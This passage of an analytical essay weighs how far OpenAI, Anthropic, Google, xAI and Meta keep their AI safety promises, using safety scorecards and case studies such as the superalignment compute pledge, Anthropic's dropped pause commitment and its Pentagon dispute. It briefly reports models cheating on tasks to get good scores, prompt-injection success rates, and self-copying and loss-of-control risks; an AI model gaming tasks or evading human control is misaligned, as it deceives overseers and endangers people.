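OpenAI scored one point higher than Anthropic. Anthropic did better on public reporting, but OpenAI gained a point for its privacy practices and two on the last commitment, for helping cancer patients get treatment sooner and for offering teachers free AI courses. Their ranking therefore doesn't show which company handles dangerous models more carefully.

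The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The members may well be more careful, but most are also very large companies that can afford to document what they do, and the forum publishes technical reports partly to help members comply with such commitments.

### What a zero means

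Model weights are the numbers that a company obtains by training a model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies did worst on the commitment to protect them. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero and none with full marks. (Their detailed tables give Palantir, which they believe builds no frontier models, full marks by default. That would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero, but weight security would still be the worst result.)

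A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. A company that protected its weights in all three of the ways it promised, but disclosed none of them, would lose 3 of the 30 points and score 90% even if it documented everything else perfectly. That ten-point loss is larger than the gap between OpenAI and Google. Companies have a good reason for secrecy here, because a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. But at least one company earned each of the three points, which suggests that the others could disclose more without much danger.

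A company's silence about a promise is stronger evidence that it hasn't kept it when companies that do keep it usually say so. A reward for reporting flaws is useless if nobody knows about it, so a company that offers one will almost certainly advertise it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of companies offer these rewards and half guard their model weights properly. Of those that offer rewards, 90% say so publicly, and of those that guard their weights properly, 30% describe how. A company that says nothing about rewards then has about a 9% chance of offering them, while one that says nothing about its weights has about a 41% chance of guarding them properly.

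Public reporting is the only commitment that a company fails by publishing nothing, because the companies promised to publish. Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, scored highest on it. OpenAI had disclosed many safety problems with o1, its best model at the time, but the researchers found no comprehensive description of the model's limitations or statement of what it was suitable for. They found no adequate report from Meta on its model's risks to society or on the results of attacks used to test it.

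A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise, either. Companies that make no image or audio models, including Anthropic, automatically received all four points for marking such content, which added 13 percentage points to their scores. Every company earned a point for belonging to a government consortium on AI safety. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

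OpenAI earned its point for advancing safety research by publishing its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The researchers didn't count what former employees said, so Jan Leike's complaint that his safety team at OpenAI had struggled to get computing power couldn't affect the score.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would surely have done anyway to attract customers. To measure the effect of a promise, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

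Some companies grade themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta says it fulfilled the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only to companies that shared more than they told the public. Publishing does share information, but companies and governments also need to exchange information that is too dangerous to publish, such as a new way around a model's safeguards, and Meta's interpretation would leave that out. Salesforce, a business software company, gave itself credit for a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, though it had not said that the programme covered its AI.

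Wang and colleagues want future commitments to be precise, to suit each signatory's business, and to require evidence the public can check. They suggest that each company publish a report within, say, six months of making its promises. Anthropic already had a web page listing its commitments and what it had done about each. They recommend that other companies do the same, but note that the page doesn't prove Anthropic met its commitments.

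### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had also signed the White House commitments, and the rest included xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. All 16 promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

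This promise was far easier to check. At least nine of the 16 companies had published a framework by the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI's was only a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before they signed, so the promise to publish required little new from them. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in July 2026, about 17 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A missing framework is much better evidence of a broken promise than a zero for weight security, because a company may have security measures it hasn't disclosed.

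Publishing a framework is also easier than writing a good one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares what the companies' frameworks contain. Eight of the nine signatories' frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Cohere's framework instead concentrates on risks in particular fields of use.

Since January 2026, California has made part of the promise compulsory by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A framework published today therefore reveals less about a leader's motives than one published in 2023, because a leader who cared nothing for safety would now have to publish one too. Its contents are still informative, since the law lets the company choose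 many of its own thresholds.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which signed the Seoul commitments, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the finding suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

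### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. It has published four editions of its index since 2024. For the latest, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies and 37 indicators. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they used press reports and a survey of the companies as well as company documents.

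Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for catastrophe. The panel included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Each reviewer graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades, counting a C as 2 and a B as 3.

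| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |

The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In the first edition, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, with Meta failing, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

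Changes as small as OpenAI's fall from C+ to C are probably noise. Its score dropped by only 0.03, and one passage of the 2026 edition still gives its grade as C+. The institute added two indicators and one reviewer between the editions. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

The changes at Meta and xAI are large enough to take more seriously. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework and testing its models more. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. For the first time since the index began, xAI also didn't return the institute's survey, so it may have lost some marks for not responding.

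The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't easily tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. It has to assume that official company reports are true, and it doesn't try to grade how well companies protect their weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, got an F for risk assessment, for example. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results. If the reports are right, DeepSeek does more testing than its grade suggests, though outsiders can't judge how good the tests were.

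The reviewers grade companies against general standards of good practice, so the grades don't directly measure whether companies keep their promises. A D can go to a company that broke a promise or to one that never made any. The index also covers subjects a company may have made no promises about, such as military use. Cumming (2025) nevertheless announced the previous edition for the institute under the headline *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

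A company can improve its grade by writing a fuller framework while removing the promise that would have been most burdensome to keep, as Anthropic's results show. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December 2025 to B− in July 2026, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat from a promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers considered its framework the most detailed, and they credited it with outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures.

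The index's reviewers saw a gap between what Hassabis says in public and how Google behaves politically, and a similar gap between Musk's statements and xAI's. The second gap reflects worse on Musk than the first does on Hassabis, because Musk controls xAI, whereas Hassabis never controlled Google. A leader's alarm about AI also doesn't predict his company's grade. Musk has long warned about extinction and Zuckerberg has dismissed such fears, but Meta's score is now twice xAI's.

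### Objections and interests

Companies have said little in reply to their grades. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that after the December 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", and xAI sent what appeared to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". Neither company disputed a particular grade in its reply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not immediately respond.

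They could fairly have objected that the institute isn't neutral. It organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely, and one of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed that statement. Another records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. These are only two of 37 indicators, but a careful company could have honest reasons to reject a ban. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that Musk supported the institute in its early years, but his company xAI received an F, which suggests no obvious bias in his favour.

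Scorecards can change what companies do. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute suggested that Anthropic could raise its score with modest effort by publishing its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. A year later Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the nine companies to have published one. Anthropic may have planned to do so anyway, but a published policy at least lets employees hold a company to its terms. The reviewers also consider how companies behave. They thought the contents of Meta's policy were reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former executive.

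### Other independent ratings

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Some of that fall may be due to changes in the index, because the researchers added new indicators and graded several companies for the first time, including xAI, which scored 14.

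IBM came first on the transparency index with a score of 95, but it had scored only 53% on the White House commitments, with zero for weight security and for rewarding people who report flaws. Both scorecards rely on disclosure, and some of the same researchers worked on both. A company can evidently be very open about how it built a model and still publish little about its specific promises.

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tests models instead of grading documents. Its tracker covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures how often a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and two of Anthropic's models cheated 4.1% of the time. The figure was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

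Google did best on another test, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that a model reads. The attackers succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. A single grade for Google would hide the difference between these results, which come from different models and different tests.

Gray Swan's approach removes much of the advantage a company gains from writing well about itself, and lets researchers grade companies that publish almost nothing. But outsiders can test only the models they can reach, and they can't tell from a model's behaviour whether its maker guards its weights, protects whistleblowers or would pause when it said it would. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did worst against hidden instructions, at 94.3%.

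### OpenAI's high score and Altman's reputation

OpenAI ranked first on the White House commitments, and Altman is the leader whom former colleagues most often accuse of dishonesty. These findings can both be right because they concern different statements. Wang and colleagues assessed documents that companies published, and none of their 30 indicators covers whether a chief executive tells his board the truth. Altman's accusers describe what he told people in private, including directors, executives and Microsoft.

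Mira Murati, for example, testified that Altman misled her about whether a model needed a safety review, but that she made sure the review took place. Anyone who later looked for evidence of testing would have found that OpenAI had reviewed the model, and would have had no reason to deduct a point. If her account is right, the company's procedure worked because she didn't rely on what Altman told her.

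The researchers also excluded leaks, journalism and the other kinds of source behind nearly all the accusations against Altman, so OpenAI's score didn't depend on whether those accusations were true. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who did see press reports, ranked OpenAI behind Anthropic. Their ranking isn't a judgement of Altman either, because they also asked different questions and graded the companies 18 months later.

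The accusations give readers some reason to be cautious about the score. Researchers who accept a company's documents at face value depend on its candour, and OpenAI's board said in 2023 that Altman had not been consistently candid with its members. Still, a false safety report would be much harder to sustain than a false remark in a meeting, because many employees help to produce the report and some of them later leave and talk.

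Altman's candour matters most where OpenAI's rules leave the final decision to its leaders. The company's safety framework lets them override the internal group that advises on whether a model is safe, and the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. OpenAI could publish every test it promised and still release a model against that group's advice. Outsiders would then depend on its leaders to disclose the disagreement.

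## Individual promises followed from announcement to outcome

Scorecards add up dozens of promises, many of them easy to keep. Readers can learn more about a leader from the promises that later became inconvenient, especially when the company published both the original promise and its reasons for changing it. Those reasons are sometimes good. One way to test them is to check whether the company already knew about the problem it cites when it made the promise, because if it did, something else must have changed.

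### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over those four years. Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply later grew tenfold, the pledge would equal 2% of the new total.

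Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never came close to getting the promised share. Six people familiar with the team's work told him that it had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between those reviews. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was involved in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it.

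Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the company. One said it had existed from the beginning. If that person is right, the quarrel between Altman and Sutskever can't be the main explanation.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI could have given the team that little without breaking the literal promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. But a team can't do four years of research in the final year, and OpenAI dissolved this team before its second year began.

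In the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), five senators asked whether the company would honour its commitment. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it would, over multiple years. It added that it had always meant the pledge for safety work across the company, not one team. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reproduces a later post in which Altman described the pledge as a commitment to "safety efforts across the entire company".

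The original announcement partly supports this defence, since OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected "many teams to contribute". But it promised the compute for controlling superintelligence, and said the new team's work would be in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If all safety work counts, OpenAI can meet the pledge partly with money it would have spent anyway. Altman also left out the words "secured to date", which made the pledge sound larger even though his version required less of the company.

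OpenAI could defend itself better by saying that it changed its mind about the research. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company would concentrate on testing the models it was developing. OpenAI had warned in 2023 that its research priorities would evolve, so a change in priorities could justify giving the chips to other researchers working on the same problem. It doesn't explain why executives turned down the team's requests for chips while the team still existed. Chips were scarce, but they were already scarce when OpenAI made the pledge, and a reserved share is useful mainly during a shortage.

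OpenAI may still keep the looser promise, since the four years end in July 2027. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training and introduced controls that increase the compute needed for parts of training by an average of 20%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Altman said in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. To check the promise, outsiders would need to know how much compute OpenAI had in July 2023 and what it counts as safety. Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which suggests that it would define safety work broadly.

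In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that got close to AGI first. Tech Brew, summarising The New Yorker, says that preserving this promise was Amodei's chief safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. According to his notes, he found out as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival. If the notes are right, OpenAI could no longer keep its promise without the consent of Microsoft, which had strong reasons to refuse, even though the wording of the promise had not changed.

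### Anthropic and the pace of the frontier

Anthropic's early statements about not speeding up AI are harder to judge because people disagree about what Amodei promised in private. Its public statements were fairly mild. In its *Core Views* essay of March 2023, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it publicly.

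That delay is good evidence of sincerity. Anthropic had a working chatbot months before ChatGPT came out and didn't release it. It couldn't have known how famous ChatGPT would become, so it expected to lose less by waiting than it did, but a company that cared only about its market would probably have released the model.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and claimed that it beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on most of the usual tests. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei had told him that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen said he had come away from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 with the impression that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to move first.

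Anthropic's published statements don't go that far. The two men may have liked what they heard and mistaken a description of current plans for a promise. But both thought they had heard much the same thing, and Amodei could have corrected them. Altman's colleagues make a similar complaint about him, though this one comes from far fewer people and there is no public record of the conversations.

In April 2023, a month after the *Core Views* essay, TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic said it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available. The company told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Anthropic had also argued in the essay that it needed frontier models for safety research, so it could reconcile the two, but someone who had read only the essay would have expected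 a more reluctant company.

Anthropic's best defence of Claude 3 is that GPT-4 was already a year old, so a slightly better model could hardly have started a race. That defence gets weaker with each later release. By 2026 Anthropic was at or near the front. Amodei justifies this position by the influence it gives the company over others, but Anthropic also wanted influence in 2022, when it held Claude back.

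### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) made its most important promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a system loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of acting on their own and copying themselves. Each higher level required stronger protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

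Anthropic then committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to protect them. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute, a measure of how much training it had in effect received, grew fourfold, and would set the tests to trigger well before the danger point. If a test triggered and the protections weren't ready, training would stop while staff investigated. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government.

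The commitment had some effect. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, although it wasn't certain that its new model needed them. The company says it developed better filters against weapons-related requests to comply.

Anthropic had already started to loosen the policy. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, less than two months before it activated ASL-3, explaining that models do not gain dangerous abilities in distinct levels. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this and that misuse by customers was the larger risk. Both explanations are reasonable, but weakening a security standard in the same month it takes effect invites suspicion.

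Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever happens from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises instead to publish safety goals, grade its own progress on them, and report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

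In a post on the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It helped run a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models had arrived by the time the trial ended. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety. Third, the protections needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that defence against the most capable governments' hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

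The strongest defence is in the policy itself. If one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research. This is the racing argument again. It could be right, and it would be perverse for Anthropic to keep a promise that made a catastrophe more likely.

But Anthropic had considered rivals in 2023, when it was well behind OpenAI. In a footnote about the danger of a "race to the bottom", it wrote that if another company's model poses a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It expected the ASL-3 rules to be "difficult, binding constraints". It also wrote that defending ASL-4 models against governments would probably take new research and years of planning. Anthropic was supposed to pause if that research did not succeed in time.

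The change in American politics and some of the evidence about ambiguous tests were new, but neither fully explains why Anthropic removed the promise. Anthropic had already planned for an ambiguous test by promising to stop and look closely at the model, and it had not made its promise conditional on government action. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful company stops and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise in advance because it thought keeping it might become too damaging.

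Anthropic followed its own rules for changing the policy, which required board approval and public notice. It had also warned from the start that it would revise the document. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. So the first policy had influence even though Anthropic later removed its central promise. California's law would not have prevented the removal, because it lets companies decide most of what their frameworks contain.

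Anthropic's candour about the change was mixed. It published both versions of the policy and, according to Firstpost, told Business Insider that it would no longer abide by the commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation. But its own post about the new version explains much of its reasoning without mentioning pausing. In the policy's change log, Anthropic calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to that post for the details. It did not disclose in either place that it had removed the commitment, which it once called perhaps the policy's most notable part.

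Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now think no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. "Broke" is slightly too strong unless Anthropic had already trained a model that its old rules would have stopped, because it withdrew the promise before having to keep it. The difference may not matter much to somebody who joined or trusted Anthropic because of the pledge. A promise to stop is useful only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because stopping would have hurt it.

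The removal is weak evidence about Amodei's motives, because an opportunist and a sincere believer in the racing argument would both have dropped the pledge. It is much better evidence about how far to rely on voluntary commitments. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May 2026, so the new promises have changed too.

### When a rival's conduct loosens the rules

Some safety frameworks contain escape clauses, which let a company lower its protections if a competitor has none. Anthropic's clauses became easier to use. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic would have had to consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case to the public.

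By May 2025 the trigger was that another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because the extra risk from its own models would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own, and press the American government to act.

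OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the competitor. That last condition requires little if the competitor has almost no safeguards.

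The reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who can already get help with a weapon from one unguarded model gains little from a second. But a second model that might escape human control adds to the danger, because it could escape even if the first doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one careless company creates a 10% chance of such a disaster, and a second company drops its safeguards and creates an independent 10% chance. The total rises from 10% to 19%, so the second company has added almost as much risk as the first and can't call its contribution small.

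These clauses can also trigger one another. The first careless company gives a second one grounds to relax its rules, and a third can then cite both. Every company could end up with weaker rules than it wanted, even if none of them acts in bad faith.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy makes its main commitments depend on rivals in this way. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and its own protections fall short of theirs. If a single rival adopts a better protection at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

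A conditional promise can be better than an unconditional one. In the two-company game described earlier, a leader who says "I will slow if you do" gives a rival a reason to slow, whereas one who always slows lets the rival race ahead without penalty. But a condition that all competitors must meet is hard to satisfy. If each of five competitors had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, and the chances were independent, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in a close race that includes at least one careless company, the situation its leaders say worries them most.

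### Google's weapons pledge and its late safety report

In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed technologies the company would not build, including weapons and others whose main purpose was to injure people. Thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and some had resigned. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue, and that the list might evolve.

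Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the new principles in a joint post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead it, and that democracies should win. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and says it will proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

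Since 2018, Russia had invaded Ukraine and drones were transforming the war. Someone who wants democracies to defend themselves can reasonably think that their best engineers should help. But the 2018 principles already allowed Google to work on national security, so support for democracies doesn't by itself explain why the company had to remove the limit on weapons. Google made the pledge when its staff were in revolt and dropped it when they had less power to object. That timing is at least as consistent with Google responding to pressure as with it changing its mind about war.

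The change is particularly awkward for Hassabis. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly secured a promise that it would never use their technology for military purposes. In July 2018 Hassabis and Musk also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. That pledge is narrower than Google's was, so Hassabis did not break it by signing the 2025 post. It would still apply to him if Google ever built such a weapon.

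Google's other lapse was smaller and clearer. In the 2023 White House commitments, it promised to publish a report on the abilities and limits of every significant new model it released to the public. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, on 25 March 2025 without a report. A short report followed 22 days later and a fuller one near the end of April. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its safety commitments.

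Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. The 2023 promise made no exception for experimental releases, and within days of the launch anyone could use the model for free. People are at most risk from an untested model when they start using it, so publishing the report late was a real failure. But the delay was only 22 days, and carelessness or haste explains it as well as a wish to hide something would.

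### xAI's framework and Musk's call for a pause

xAI met the Seoul deadline for a safety framework only with a draft, which it published on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The draft applied only to unspecified future models, and xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. It let that second deadline pass in May without acknowledging it, launched its new model Grok 4 in July, and published the finished framework on 20 August.

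xAI chose the second deadline itself in February, when it knew how many people it had, and it found the staff to train and release a frontier model in the meantime. This weakens the most charitable explanation, which is that xAI was a new company growing extremely fast, with few people to write such documents.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI about two weeks earlier, though this became public only in April. When he announced the company in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could but didn't think it was realistic.

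Musk did not strictly violate the letter's terms. xAI released its first model, Grok, in November 2023, more than seven months after the letter, and the company itself described it as weaker than GPT-4. The letter was also a request to others, and in it the signatories made no promise about what they would do if the laboratories refused. Musk could have sincerely wanted everyone to stop and still chosen to compete when they didn't.

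A pause would have helped xAI catch up, since it would have held back OpenAI and hardly affected a company with no model. Musk therefore gave up nothing by signing the letter and might have benefited from it, so his signature is very weak evidence that he wanted AI to slow down for safety reasons. He would have been more candid if he had told the public about xAI when he signed.

### Anthropic's refusal to remove two limits for the Pentagon

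In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to require AI contractors to accept any lawful use. He met Amodei on 24 February, the day the weaker Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, and gave him until that Friday to agree.

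Amodei refused on the Thursday, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the request. He argued that AI can combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not kept pace. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a person. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and he supported many other military uses of Claude.

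The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. The second point has some merit. Voters cannot remove the head of Anthropic as they can a government, and it would be odd for each of a democracy's suppliers to set its own rules of war. But a supplier is normally free to decline a contract, and Anthropic was defending terms that the Pentagon had already accepted.

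The government did more than end the contract. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. The label also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued in March, and its executives told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue.

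The first two rulings were provisional and favoured different sides. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's declaration, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related Pentagon designation, made under a separate law, while it considered the case. Judge Lin's decision concerned whether the government had retaliated, so it did not establish that Anthropic was right about surveillance or weapons, or that the Pentagon had to keep buying from it.

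The refusal is one of the strongest signs of sincerity from any of the five leaders, because Amodei knew of the threat before he answered and could have avoided it by signing. The episode also brought Anthropic admiration and new customers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps that weekend. Amodei might have hoped for some of that, but refusing for that reason would have been a large gamble, because the government's punishment was far more predictable than the public's enthusiasm.

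Amodei's refusal is a signal only about those two limits, however. In the same week that he accepted a serious commercial risk to keep promises about how customers could use Claude, he withdrew a promise about when Anthropic would stop building more powerful models. The racing argument may explain the difference. Someone who believes it can refuse the Pentagon without losing his place in the race, but he would risk that place by pausing. A critic could reply that Anthropic keeps expensive promises as long as they don't threaten its place at the front.

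### The verdicts

| Promise | Best defence of the company's conduct | What counts against the defence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 compute for controlling superintelligence | It expected many teams to contribute | It promised this on top of ordinary safety work | Replaced by a looser promise |
| OpenAI: help a careful rival that nears AGI first | The wording never changed | Microsoft had a veto, according to Amodei's notes | Weakened, if the notes are right |
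| Anthropic: avoid speeding up the frontier | Others had already started the race | It is now at or near the front itself | Weakened; the alleged private promise is unproven |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Stopping alone might help careless rivals | It had rejected that excuse in 2023 | Replaced by conditional promises |
| Google: build no AI for weapons | War and competition between states had changed | The old rule already allowed other defence work | Replaced by a general test of benefits and risks |
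| Google: a report with each major release | Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental | The promise had no such exception | Broken; the report came late |
| xAI: a finished safety framework by May 2025 | It was a young company | It had set the deadline itself | Broken; the framework came three months late |
| Anthropic: two limits on military use | No change to defend | The refusal also won it customers | Kept in February 2026, at a high cost |

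The table leaves out Musk's signature on the pause letter because he promised nothing by signing it. It also leaves out Meta because Zuckerberg has made fewer promises of this kind. The table doesn't show how often AI companies keep their promises, because its cases were chosen from those that journalists, courts or the companies themselves documented, and people document broken promises far more often than quietly kept ones.

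## Lobbying, political spending and personal stakes

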